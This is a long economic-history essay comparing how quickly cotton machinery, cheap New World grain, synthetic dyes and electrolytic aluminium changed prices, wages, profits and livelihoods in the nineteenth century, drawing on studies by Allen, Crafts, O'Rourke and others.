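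The machines replaced cotton spinners before wool and flax spinners because cotton was the easiest fibre to mechanise. Workers destroyed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them. According to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), households felt the loss of work from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared descriptions of local work in more than 200 sources. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. But when a government commission surveyed parishes for its 1834 report on poor relief, 34 percent of the 1,563 that replied had little or irregular work for women, and another 14 percent had none. Of the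 individual places Schneider traced from Young's account to the survey, more than 40 percent had spinning around 1770. None reported any in the 1830s, when half had only little or irregular work for women.

Besides machines, possible causes included rapid population growth and hardship in farming after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Still, several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and the textile factories offered few replacement jobs. In 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. Men had also taken over much of the spinning that remained. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024), a study of one manufacturer's records from 1788–92, attributes this mainly to the strength needed to work the early mules by hand.

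### The handloom weavers

Cheap yarn was at first very good for weavers. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to earlier studies cited in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. William Radcliffe, who grew up in a weaving family, later called 1788 to 1803 the trade's "golden age".

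By 1830 weavers again earned 75 pence a week, but the cost of living was about 40 percent higher than in the early 1780s, on the index Harley used, so they were considerably poorer than before the boom. Power looms were only part of the reason. Harley finds that weavers' real pay began to fall soon after 1800, when there were few of them, because high wages had drawn many people into the trade. Napoleon's blockade and Britain's response to it then cut exports.

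In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) argues that the hand-loom weavers' golden age helped bring about the power loom, which ended it. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman with no knowledge of machinery, set out to build a power loom in 1784. He spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable one, and gave up after a 400-loom mill using his design burned down. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803.

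Horrocks's loom passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women at lower wages. Another invention of 1803, a machine that stiffened the warp with flour paste before weaving, let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. Even so, the loom barely covered its costs. Allen argues that if weavers had still earned what they did in 1770, inventors would have needed a much better machine for power weaving to be profitable, and that developing one would have cost far more.

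Power looms then got faster, reaching about 76 shuttle passes a minute after 1822, 100 by 1836 and 130 in 1842. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained. The high price of weaving had attracted inventors to the bottleneck, but almost 40 years passed between Cartwright's first attempt and the loom of 1822. Many weavers stayed in the trade long after their pay had collapsed.

### Profits in the mills

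Arkwright became very rich, but competition soon took away most of the advantage of owning a spinning machine. In 1787 cotton manufacturers asked the government for protection because Indian cloth was selling for 20 percent less than they could afford to charge.

Harley calculated the profits of three firms from their accounts. Cardwell and Birley, which supplied yarn to handloom weavers, earned an average of 11.4 percent a year on its capital between 1777 and 1809, with annual results ranging from a 10 percent loss to a 45 percent gain. Samuel Greg's water-powered spinning mill earned 10 to 13 percent between 1797 and 1815, depending on how quickly its machinery is assumed to have worn out. The Gray brothers' mule-spinning firm lost an average of £261 a year between 1801 and 1810, although its accounts probably omit some interest paid to the family. All three firms went on to prosper, so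 typical returns in the industry may have been lower.

Greg's accounts record £69,047 in the bank in September 1810, two-thirds of the firm's total assets. They don't support some historians' argument that cotton grew slowly because mills could expand only by reinvesting their profits. Harley concludes that the industry expanded fast enough to pass its cost savings on to customers, and sees no evidence of exceptional profits after the 1780s.

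### Slow growth in the whole economy

Newer estimates suggest that the great inventions transformed the British economy more slowly than historians once thought. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. From the 1980s, Crafts and Harley revised the estimates sharply downwards. The newer figures that Crafts uses show growth of 0.43 percent a year between 1770 and 1800, 0.31 percent between 1800 and 1830, and 0.92 percent between 1830 and 1860. On these figures, output per worker rose by about 10 percent between 1800 and 1830, compared with 47 percent at Deane and Cole's rate.

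Cotton was too small an industry to raise national productivity growth by much. If an industry produces 5 percent of national output and its productivity grows by 4 percent a year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of British workers, and cotton was only one part of textiles. Most farming and services had changed little, and steam power contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Harley adds that cotton had weak links to other industries, so cheap yarn did little to lower their costs.

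Estimates from a different method also show a gradual change. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate productivity in England since 1250. They found that productivity grew 2 percent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output to structural change, as land became less important to production.

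### Engels' pause

The gains from this modest growth may also not have reached most workers for decades. Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

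Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent, and the rate of profit on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. Profits at the cotton firms Harley studied are consistent with the lower rate, but the firms' records end too early to test the later rise.

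Allen explains the pause as a shortage of capital. New techniques could make workers more productive, but each new job needed equipment, and each worker who moved to a city needed housing, streets and other infrastructure. Employers could rarely substitute labour for capital. In Allen's model, the elasticity of substitution was only about 0.2 in 1810, so capital, the scarce input, earned high returns. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so landowners and capitalists had to finance all investment, with a growing share coming from profits. Around 1850 the capital stock caught up with what the new techniques required, and wages began to rise with output.

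The model reproduces the timing of the pause well. Allen set its parameters using income shares from 1770 and 1860 only, so the match in the years between is evidence for the model. His profit figures are less secure because he calculated them as what remained of national income after wages and rents. Any error in output or wages therefore changes the profit share.

### Disputes over wages and population

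Crafts accepts that wages lagged behind output but thinks Allen exaggerated the gap. He calculates that Allen's method gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker, not 46 percent. Using newer output data and a cost-of-living index that Allen had built, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27 percent. By 1850 they had risen by 54 and 49 percent, so the gap had nearly closed.

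Crafts also objects that Allen calculated labour's share by comparing wages with the prices of what workers buy, rather than the prices of what they produce. Suppose a worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the factory's goods become 20 percent cheaper. The worker can buy no more bread, but the employer must sell 25 percent more goods to cover the wage. Measuring how employers and workers divide income therefore requires the prices of what workers produce. Using those prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, mostly at the expense of landowners.

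This correction matters more for the claim that factory owners took the workers' share than for the claim that workers had to wait. In Crafts's own series, the buying power of the average wage rose by only 14 percent between 1770 and 1830. Cheaper exports, such as cotton cloth, did little for families who spent most of their money on food.

Other historians find faster wage growth. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35 percent. Either figure would remove most or all of the gap between wages and output. Allen finds Clark's wage and output series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either higher estimate.

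Population growth may also explain low wages. It accelerated from about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that the additional people would have reduced real wages by about 25 percent in the pre-industrial economy. On this view, the new technology prevented that fall, and even a small rise in wages was a good result. Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the Counterfactual*, estimate that the economy could support population growth of only 0.4 percent a year without wages falling before 1760, but 1.5 percent afterwards.

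The two explanations are compatible. In Allen's model too, a larger workforce needs more capital, so rapid population growth would prolong the shortage of capital. Bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, may also have held wages down. So not all of the 60 years of near-stagnant wages can be counted as time that spinning machines took to benefit workers.

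### The four lags

Yarn prices lagged Arkwright's 1769 patent by about 25 years for fine and medium yarn and by more than 35 for coarse yarn. Machines probably spun most British cotton within 20 years of the patent. Even at 1.2 hanks per spindle a day, a low rate for the time, the 1.9 million machine spindles of 1787 could do the work of about 290,000 hand spinners. Growth in total output clearly accelerated only after about 60 years, and typical wages rose substantially only after 70.

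These dates hide large differences between the people involved.

| Group | Cheaper yarn or cloth | Majority use of machines | Effect on incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners | Lowered the value of their work from the 1780s | In cotton by the late 1780s; in wool and flax by the 1830s | Many still lacked work after 65 years |
| Handloom weavers | Raised demand for their work from the 1780s | Power looms dominant by 1850 | Pay peaked after 36 years; back to its old level after 61 |
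| Mill owners | Ended exceptional profits by the late 1780s | Machine spinning dominant in about 20 years | Large early gains for Arkwright; ordinary returns for later entrants |
| Buyers of cloth | Calico at half its early-1780s price by about 1805 and a fifth by the late 1820s | No new equipment or skills needed | Savings limited by cloth's share of their budget |

Total output began to grow faster at about the same date for all four groups, but by 1830 the hand spinners had lost their trade and the weavers had lost their high wages.

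Average wages also understate the income lag, because they don't include what a household lost when its women stopped spinning. If spinning had provided 30 percent of a family's income and nothing replaced it, the other members had to earn 43 percent more to compensate. On Crafts's figures for average real wages, such a family would still have been 11 percent poorer in 1840 than in 1770, and would have recovered only during the 1840s.

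## Cheap American and Russian grain in Europe, 1870–1913

After 1870 food became cheaper in Europe, as cloth had after the introduction of cotton machinery. Wheat from North America, Russia and later Argentina reached European ports at prices that many local farmers couldn't match. Historians call this the grain invasion. Railways and steamships had made it possible to supply Europe from farmland thousands of kilometres away. Bread buyers gained, while landowners and grain farmers lost. Governments could limit the fall in domestic prices by taxing or restricting imports, and they made very different choices.

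### From the prairie to Liverpool

Steamships took decades to affect the grain trade. Regular transatlantic steam service began in 1838, but until 1860 steamers carried mainly passengers, mail and valuable cargo. Screw propellers, steel hulls and the compound engine, which burned less coal, then made steam transport cheap enough for bulk goods. Even in 1874, steamers carried 90 percent of the tea shipped from Calcutta to Britain but only a third of the rice (Findlay and O'Rourke 2003, *Commodity Market Integration, 1500–2000*).

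American railways spread through the Midwest after the Civil War ended in 1865, and Russian railway building began to grow rapidly at about the same time. The British Board of Trade recorded the cost of sending a quarter of wheat (eight bushels, or about 220 kg) from Chicago to Liverpool. These costs are in the table in shillings (s.) and pence (d.), with twelve pence to the shilling.

| Leg of the journey | 1868 | 1902 | Fall |
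|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago to New York, by lake and rail | 6s. 11d. | 1s. 11d. | 72 percent |
| Chicago to New York, by rail alone | 10s. 2d. | 2s. 11d. | 71 percent |
| New York to Liverpool, by steamer | 4s. 7½d. | 11½d. | 79 percent |

The cost of the Atlantic crossing fell by a larger percentage, but the inland journey accounted for most of the saving because it had cost more to begin with. A merchant who used the lake route saved 5s. on the way to New York and 3s. 8d. at sea. The gap between wheat prices in Iowa and New York City shrank from 69 percent in 1870 to 19 percent in 1910. In Russia, the gap between grain prices in Odessa and St Petersburg began to narrow in the 1870s.

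Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024) report in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* that Britain's wheat imports rose from 1.4 million quarters in 1846 to 9 million in 1871. By 1901 they had reached nearly 16 million. The New World's share rose from 17 percent in 1846 to 43 percent in 1871 and 95 percent in 1901. Russian exporters sold much of their grain on the Continent instead of in Britain.

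### How far the price gap closed

Economists judge how far two markets have merged by the gap between their prices. If wheat is cheaper in Chicago than in Liverpool by more than the cost of shipping it, merchants can profit by shipping it until the gap shrinks to roughly that cost. Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson's *Globalization and History* (1999) reports that wheat cost about 58 percent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, 18 percent more in 1895 and 16 percent more in 1913.

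Persson (2002), in *Mind the Gap!*, argues that such estimates exaggerate both the convergence in prices and the share of it due to transport. They compare one grade of American wheat with an average of English wheats, although prices could differ by 15 to 35 percent between grades within a single market. The same method makes wheat appear cheaper in Denmark than in the United States at a time when Denmark was importing it, which would have meant a loss on every cargo.

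Persson instead compared weekly prices of the same American red wheat in New York and London. Freight between New York and Britain was about 11 percent of the New York price in the 1850s and 7.5 percent in the 1890s. Freight rates fell a long way from the mid-1870s, but so did the price of wheat. Persson attributes most of the price convergence to better information. Ejrnes and Persson note that before the telegraph, a message from Chicago to Liverpool and its reply took three or four weeks, so a merchant had to guess what a cargo would fetch on arrival and needed a wide margin to cover the risk.

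The Board of Trade's figures partly support Persson. In 1868 the whole journey from Chicago to Liverpool cost about 19 percent of the New York price, so freight can't account for most of a 58 percent gap. But Persson's series starts at New York and omits the inland journey, where most of the saving occurred. Sharp, another economic historian, adds that growing American supply drove the trade along with falling transport costs. Railways contributed to that growth in supply too, since few farmers would plough land if they couldn't sell the crop.

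British wheat became much cheaper relative to meat, dairy produce, wool and other pastoral goods. Heblich and colleagues find that its relative price was 15 percent lower in 1846–71 than in 1815–46, and another 26 percent lower in 1871–1901.

### Land rents and real wages

The supply of farmland is nearly fixed, so landowners bear much of the loss from cheap grain. When the price of wheat drops, tenants can't afford to pay as much for wheat land, and the landlord must accept a lower rent or find another use for it. O'Rourke's *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (1997) estimates that cheap grain lowered rents throughout Europe, by amounts that varied by country, and that it raised real wages in Britain but lowered them elsewhere.

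Cheap grain lowered the cost of living for workers everywhere, but it also reduced the demand for farm labour, which pushed down wages as displaced farm workers competed for other jobs. In an invented example, grain takes 20 percent of a worker's budget and its price falls by 25 percent, which cuts the cost of living by 5 percent. If few workers farm and wages fall by only 1 percent, the average worker can buy about 4 percent more. If half the workforce farms and wages fall by 8 percent, the average worker can buy about 3 percent less. In the early 1870s, agriculture employed about 15 percent of British workers and nearly half of French workers.

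O'Rourke and Williamson (2002) find that wages had long been falling relative to land rents but began to rise steeply early in the nineteenth century, decades before the grain invasion. They conclude that Europe's opening to trade mattered as much for this reversal as industrialisation did.

### Wheat parishes and grazing parishes

Even within Britain, the effects varied greatly from place to place. Eastern England is drier and flatter, which suits wheat, while the wetter west is better for grass. Heblich and colleagues used climate and soil data to rate how well suited more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales were to wheat. They then compared parishes above and below the median, allowing for differences such as distance from London, Manchester, coalfields and market towns. Farmers and landlords don't control the climate, so this comparison reduces the risk of attributing some other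 local decline to cheap wheat.

Between 1801 and 1841, population followed similar trends in the wheat parishes and the other parishes. The trends diverged after Britain repealed its grain tariffs in 1846, and the difference was statistically significant from 1871 on. By 1901 the population of the wheat parishes was about 18 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Property values there fell by about 24 percent relative to the rest. More people in wheat areas needed poor relief, although the difference had narrowed somewhat by the last two decades of the century, probably because many people had left. More than two-thirds of moves between parishes covered less than 50 km.

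Between 1871 and 1901 the area under cereals shrank by 29 percent and permanent pasture grew by 35 percent. Grazing needed fewer workers than ploughing, sowing and harvesting, so landlords who switched could limit their losses while labourers still lost their jobs. Farm machinery could also have reduced rural employment, but better machines for growing grain should have encouraged farmers to grow more of it, not less.

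Comparing parishes can't show whether the country as a whole gained, so Heblich and colleagues built a model in which workers can move and landlords can't. They used it to calculate the effect of a 19 percent fall in the relative price of arable products, with everything else held constant. In the model, rents fell by up to 10 percent in the best wheat areas and rose by up to 10 percent in the worst, where incoming workers raised the demand for land. After allowing for the lower cost of living, rents rose in most parishes. This seems to conflict with O'Rourke's finding, but the model covers all land and buildings, including those in towns, and cheap wheat affected landowners in rural Essex very differently from those on the edge of Manchester.

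Workers' expected welfare, which takes account of wages, prices and how much people like where they live, rose by 3.65 percent from 1846 to 1901. Slides by Heblich and colleagues give 4.13 percent, under different assumptions about how easily land changes use. The cost-share rule gives a similar figure, since a household that spent a fifth of its budget on arable products would save 3.8 percent of its budget if their price fell by 19 percent.

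### Why Britain kept its ports open

Britain's main political dispute over cheap grain had come a generation earlier. The wars with France between 1792 and 1815 disrupted imports, made food expensive and enriched landowners, who tried to keep those gains in peacetime. The Corn Law of 1815 banned wheat imports whenever the British price was below 82.5 shillings a quarter, which kept the ports almost entirely closed to foreign wheat until 1825. Parliament replaced the ban with a sliding scale of duties in 1828.

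Manufacturers paid for a national campaign against the Corn Laws, and bad harvests and the Irish famine added to the pressure. Robert Peel's government repealed them in 1846, which split the Tory party. By then, landowners had delayed free trade in grain for 31 years. The duty fell to a shilling a quarter by 1849 and disappeared in 1869. Findlay and O'Rourke wonder whether the wars postponed free trade in Europe by several decades, by creating groups that depended on protection, but say they don't know.

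When American wheat arrived in quantity, British landowners no longer had the power to bring the duties back, even during the two decades that people at the time called the great agricultural depression. In 1903 Joseph Chamberlain began a campaign for tariffs, including duties on food. Opponents warned voters that bread would cost more, and the Conservatives and their allies lost the 1906 election by a landslide. By then, fewer than one in ten British workers were in agriculture.

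### German and French tariffs

The owners of Prussia's large eastern estates had once sold grain to Britain and supported free trade, but they turned to protection in the 1870s, when American and Russian grain began to undercut them at home. They allied with iron and steel makers, who wanted protection from British competition, and in 1879 Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's government put duties on both grain and iron. The estate owners had political influence far beyond their numbers because Prussia's electoral system favored people who paid more tax.

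The people hurt by cheap grain made up a large share of French voters, since all adult men could vote, nearly half the workforce farmed, and many farmers owned their land. France raised its duty on wheat sharply in 1885 and 1887. Its best-known tariff, which Jules Méline steered through parliament in 1892, extended protection to a wide range of farm and factory goods but left the wheat duty unchanged. Parliament raised that duty again in 1894.

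The table compares each duty with that year's average British wheat price, which is a guide to what wheat cost without protection.

| Country and year | Duty on a tonne of wheat | Share of British price |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1879 | 10 marks | 5 percent |
| Germany, 1885 | 30 marks | 19 percent |
| Germany, 1887 | 50 marks | 33 percent |
| Germany, 1892 (treaty partners) | 35 marks | 25 percent |
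| Germany, 1906 (treaty partners) | 55 marks | 42 percent |
| France, 1885 | 30 francs | 16 percent |
| France, 1887 | 50 francs | 27 percent |
| France, 1894 | 70 francs | 53 percent |

Germany lowered its grain duty only once, when Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, signed trade treaties that gave German industry better access to foreign markets in return. Landowners and farmers responded by founding the Agrarian League in 1893, and a law passed in 1902 reversed the cut starting in 1906.

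The duties cancelled about half of the fall in the price of wheat. The British price fell 40 percent, from an average of about 55 shillings a quarter in 1871–75 to 33 shillings in 1909–13. If German and French buyers paid the British price plus their own country's duty, the price they paid fell by slightly less than 20 percent over the same period. The true figures would differ somewhat, because large French harvests sometimes pushed the price there below this level. Still, O'Rourke also finds that prices in the rest of Europe converged less with American prices than British prices did.

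### What protection cost consumers

A tariff raises the price of home-grown grain as well as imported grain, because local farmers have no reason to sell for less than imports cost. If a country eats 100 tonnes of wheat, imports 15 of them and charges a duty of 50 marks a tonne, consumers pay 5,000 marks more. The treasury collects 750 of this, and the other 4,250 go to domestic growers and their landlords, or cover the extra cost of growing wheat on poor land.

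In 1887 Germany taxed both wheat and rye, its main bread grain, at 50 marks a tonne. A family that ate a tonne of bread grain a year would have paid up to 50 marks extra, or 7 percent of an income of 700 marks. A landowner who sold 200 tonnes would have gained up to 10,000 marks. Because of tariffs, consumers received only part of the saving from cheap grain.

O'Rourke's wage estimates complicate this account. If cheap grain lowered real wages in countries with many farm workers, some labourers as well as landlords had reason to support a tariff, and free trade would not have made the average French worker better off immediately. The tariffs protected landlords' rents, but they also slowed the loss of farm jobs. The clearest losers from the tariffs were urban workers, who paid more for bread and had no land or farm job to protect.

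The effect of cheap grain on rural workers also depended on how easily people could leave. In *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, Bräuer and Kersting find that competition from grain grown in the Americas reduced employment and total income in Prussia between 1870 and 1913, but didn't reduce income per head or polarise politics. They attribute this to the large number of people who moved away. Prussia had tariffs for most of the period, so the study can't show what would have happened under free trade, but it weakens the argument that rural incomes could be maintained only if grain prices stayed high.

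### Denmark's move into livestock

Denmark had exported grain, so falling prices threatened it too. But its farmers already kept cattle and pigs, which they could feed with cheap foreign grain, and the government kept grain imports duty-free. In 1882 farmers at Hjedding in western Jutland founded the country's first cooperative dairy. Members delivered their milk to a shared steam-powered cream separator, so even a farmer with a few cows could supply butter good enough to export. By 1900 there were about a thousand such dairies, and Denmark was selling large amounts of butter and bacon to Britain.

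Danish farmers thus used the cheap grain that competed with their own crops as animal feed. English farmers who replaced wheat with pasture did something similar, but grazing kept far fewer people at work in the countryside than milking cows, feeding pigs and making butter. Not every region could have copied the Danes, who had a rich market for butter and bacon a short voyage away. If the much larger German and French farm sectors had made the same move, they would have driven down the prices on which Danish farmers relied.

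### A fast shock with modest gains

The grain invasion was quick by the standards of its time. Most of the measured fall in the price gap between Chicago and Liverpool came in the 25 years after 1870, and by the 1880s Britain was importing more than half of its wheat. Within about 15 years of the American Civil War, English wheat villages were visibly falling behind and Germany had introduced its first new tariff. Cotton machinery, by comparison, took about 60 years to produce a clear acceleration in British output.

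Imported wheat could spread quickly because it was a close substitute for domestic wheat. Bakers used the same ovens and households ate the same bread, although millers needed new techniques to get the best from hard American wheats. Workers could also move. Between one census and the next, about 30 percent of the men whom Heblich and colleagues traced moved to a different registration district, which typically covered about 20 parishes.

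The spread of cheap grain looks slower if measured from the first regular Atlantic steam service, which began more than three decades before American grain arrived in large amounts. The wheat parishes were still declining in 1901. The quick effects mostly shifted income and people from one place to another. Over 55 years, British workers gained the equivalent of about 4 percent, less than two or three years of ordinary economic growth at the time.

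Consumers in Germany and France were not yet getting the full benefit of cheap foreign grain when the First World War began. Germany suspended its grain duties in August 1914, within days of going to war and after 35 years of protection. This allowed Germans to buy foreign wheat at the world price, but the British navy was already cutting off shipments.

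## Synthetic dyes and aluminium, 1869–1920

Imported wheat spread quickly because bakers could use it much as they had used local wheat. Synthetic dyes were an even closer substitute for plant dyes, since chemists had learned to make the same molecules from coal tar. Aluminium also became cheap in the late nineteenth century. Its price fell much further than indigo's, but for decades manufacturers found few uses for it.

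### Alizarin and the madder fields

For centuries, dyers made lasting reds from the root of madder, a field crop. The dye manufacturer Ivan Levinstein, quoted in HackerNoon's *The Alizarine Industry*, put the annual crop at 70,000 tons, worth £3.15 million. Britain used nearly £1 million worth. France was a leading grower. Madder brought three-quarters of a century of prosperity to the Vaucluse, the district around Avignon, according to *Tinctorial Plants in the Economy of Vaucluse during the XIXth Century*.

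The root owes its colour to alizarin. In 1868 the German chemists Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann found that they could break alizarin down to anthracene, which occurs in coal tar, a waste product of gasworks. They then made alizarin from anthracene by oxidising it, treating the product with bromine and heating it with strong alkali, which replaced the bromine with oxygen. Bromine was expensive, and Rzepa (2018) explains that costs fell sharply once chemists found a way to do without it. The German company BASF and the English chemist William Perkin filed patents for the same improved route one day apart in June 1869. According to *The British chemical industry and the indigo trade* (2009), the two divided the market, with Perkin's firm keeping the British trade and BASF taking continental Europe and the United States.

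Perkin's firm was soon making more than 400 tonnes a year and charging less than half the price of the natural dye. Open University's *The birth of synthetic dyeing* concludes that this destroyed the madder industry "almost overnight". The exact timing is less clear. According to CAMEO's *Alizarin, natural*, textile dyers gave up madder after synthetic alizarin went on sale in 1871, and by the early 1880s Levinstein reported that nobody grew it for dye any more. But by some figures, southern France still produced 25,000 tonnes in 1881. If those figures are right, the collapse took ten or fifteen years rather than two or three.

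### The search for a cheap indigo

Indigo, the most important blue dye, had a bigger market. *Plantation science* (Kumar, 2007) reports that between 1880 and 1896 the world's plantations produced about 80 million marks' worth of indigo a year, as much as the combined sales of all Europe's coal-tar dye factories.

The chemist Adolf Baeyer began studying indigo in 1865 and made it in the laboratory in 1878, then by a different route in 1880. BASF used the second route to make a product for printing cloth, but it cost twice as much as natural indigo and few printers bought it. Baeyer had worked out the molecule's structure by 1883, but nobody had a cheap enough starting material. In 1890 Carl Heumann in Zurich found a route from naphthalene, which is abundant in coal tar. BASF and a rival, Hoechst, bought the rights and spent seven more years on development. BASF launched its synthetic indigo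 in July 1897, and Hoechst soon followed. According to BASF's *Who we are*, the work took 17 years and cost 18 million gold marks, which was more than the company's share capital.

Planters in India made the dye by soaking indigo leaves in water until they fermented, then beating air into the liquid until the blue settled out. The German factories also finished by letting air turn a dissolved compound blue, but they obtained that compound differently.

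### Indian exports after 1897

Much of the best indigo came from Tirhut, a region of Bihar in north-eastern India. *The Political Economy of Indigo farming in India and Champaran Satyagraha* (Singh, 2017) says the industry there involved about 370,000 acres, 700 Englishmen and 1.5 million local workers. The table converts Singh's figures for Indian exports to tonnes. Prices up to 1902 are the average value of all indigo exported, in rupees (about 15 to the pound). Prices from 1906 are London prices, so the two series are not comparable.

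| Year | Exports (tonnes) | Price per hundredweight |
|---|---|---|
| 1896–97 | 8,610 | 258 rupees |
| 1897–98 | 6,800 | 228 rupees |
| 1898–99 | 6,870 | 220 rupees |
| 1899–1900 | 5,660 | 242 rupees |
| 1900–01 | 5,210 | 208 rupees |
| 1901–02 | 4,560 | 206 rupees |
| 1906–07 | 1,780 | £20 6s. |
| 1907–08 | 1,650 | £20 1s. |
| 1908–09 | 1,270 | £20 11s. |
| 1909–10 | 920 | £20 1s. |
| 1910–11 | 860 | £20 15s. |
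| 1911–12 | 980 | £20 2s. |
| 1912–13 | 600 | £17 10s. |

Exports fell by 47 percent in five years, 79 percent in ten and 93 percent in sixteen. Poor harvests may explain part of the early decline. Tirhut's exports were almost as low in 1892–93, well before BASF's launch, as in 1899–1900, but they recovered within two years, whereas after 1900 they kept falling.

The price of natural indigo fell much less than the quantity. The average export value dropped by only 20 percent between 1896–97 and 1901–02, although Macmillan's *Global Trade*, a textbook, says Indian producers cut their prices drastically. London prices then hardly changed until 1912. Planters had costs to cover and could grow other crops on their land, so most of them probably stopped growing indigo before its price could fall very far.

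### The same molecule in the same vats

Dyers could switch to synthetic indigo without new vats or skills because it behaved like the natural dye. With either one, a dyer dissolved the indigo in a vat with chemicals that turned it pale, dipped the cloth, and hung it in the air until the blue returned. A newspaper article of the time, *Artificial Indigo*, described the synthetic dye as a material that "answers all of the purposes of the real indigo" at a price the plantations couldn't match.

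German firms had already tried to take indigo's market with other synthetic blue dyes. Kumar reports that these largely failed because they faded more easily than indigo. Synthetic indigo was purer and more uniform than natural indigo, which saved buyers some trouble. The strength of natural indigo varied from batch to batch, so buyers and sellers in Britain routinely hired chemists to test it before agreeing on a price.

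Synthetic and natural indigo are the same molecule, so the elasticity of substitution between them is close to infinite, and a small difference in price is enough to move almost every buyer. Synthetic indigo passed half of the market soon after 1902, about five years after its launch, assuming that dyers used as much indigo in total as before and ignoring the smaller crops grown outside India. If cheaper indigo led dyers to use more, synthetic indigo reached half of the market sooner.

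### Planters and their tenants

The planters asked for a tariff, but Britain was committed to free trade and refused. They turned to science instead, and between 1898 and 1904 five laboratories and experimental farms opened in Bihar. By 1903 the government was paying for all the research. The chemists achieved little, but by mid-1903 botanists had found that a variety from Java yielded 50 percent more dye than the local plant. At the same cost per acre, the dye would have cost a third less to grow. But each trial took a year because the plant needed that long to mature, and the variety still had to adapt to Bihar's soil and climate. Exports had already fallen to about a quarter of their 1895–96 peak.

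The planters passed much of the loss on to their tenants. In Champaran, one of the indigo districts, tenants had to plant indigo on three-twentieths of their land or pay a penalty of 100 rupees. According to Singh, planters raised rents and imposed new charges as indigo became unprofitable, and some forced tenants to grow rice instead. After 1908 farmers refused to grow indigo, and some killed planters and managers. A farmer named Raj Kumar Sukul persuaded Mohandas Gandhi to come to Champaran in 1917, where Gandhi led his first campaign of civil disobedience in India. A law of May 1918 abolished the obligation to grow indigo. It took tenants more than twenty years to get free of the indigo system, though many had never wanted to grow the crop and might have welcomed its end.

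The First World War briefly revived natural indigo by cutting off German dye exports. According to Hansard (1915), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the government of India was helping planters obtain Java seed and improve their methods. By 1916 it had a new research branch for indigo, with a committee of experts in Britain to review the results (Hansard, 1916). Reviews in History describes renewed British interest in the crop. But the revival depended on the shortage, and Britain was also building up its own production of synthetic dyes.

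### The Hall–Héroult process

Aluminium is the most plentiful metal in the earth's crust, but it binds tightly to oxygen. Before 1886 manufacturers extracted it mainly with sodium, and needed three pounds of sodium for each pound of aluminium. Today in Science History reports that the chemist Hamilton Castner got the price of sodium down to 25 cents a pound, but even then the sodium for a pound of aluminium cost 75 cents. Electricity was an alternative, but passing a current through an aluminium salt in water yields aluminium hydroxide instead of metal. According to the Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall*, Hall in Ohio and Héroult in France avoided this problem in 1886 by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral that contains no water, and passing a current through it. The current separated the oxide into liquid aluminium, which sank to the bottom,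 and oxygen, which combined with the carbon rods that carried the current.

Prices collapsed within about ten years. The table gives average American prices from Plunkert, in *Aluminum*.

| Year | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 17.00 |
| 1872 | 9.00 |
| 1887 | 8.00 |
| 1895 | 0.59 |
| 1898 | 0.31 |
| 1900 | 0.33 |
| 1910 | 0.22 |
| 1914 | 0.19 |
| 1916 | 0.61 |
| 1920 | 0.33 |

The price of aluminium fell by 93 percent from 1887 to 1895. The starting price is uncertain, because Castner was selling aluminium made with sodium for $4 a pound in 1889. Measured from $4, the fall reached 90 percent in 1897, still only 11 years after the electrolytic process was invented.

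Competition accounted for much of the drop in aluminium's price. Hall's company, the Pittsburgh Reduction Company (later Alcoa), began production at a pilot plant in 1888. ASM International reports that the plant first made 50 pounds a day, which sold at $8 a pound, and later 450 pounds a day at $2. The company then sued a rival, Cowles, over its patents. During the trial, the court barred Cowles from selling below a price of Pittsburgh's choosing. Hanners (2017) writes that Pittsburgh chose $1.50, and that this became the market price for several months. When European producers offered aluminium for as little as 56 cents, Pittsburgh cut its price to 50 cents, which was close to its cost. Like Arkwright's patent on the water frame, Hall's had kept the price well above the cost of production. Pittsburgh won the case in January 1893.

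### A cheap metal with few users

American aluminium output grew very fast, but from almost nothing. In the early 1880s the country produced 1,000 to 3,000 troy ounces a year, or at most about 200 pounds. It produced a million pounds in 1895 and, according to ASM International, Pittsburgh's output reached five million pounds in 1900. Pittsburgh's 1900 output amounted to about one ounce per American, worth two cents.

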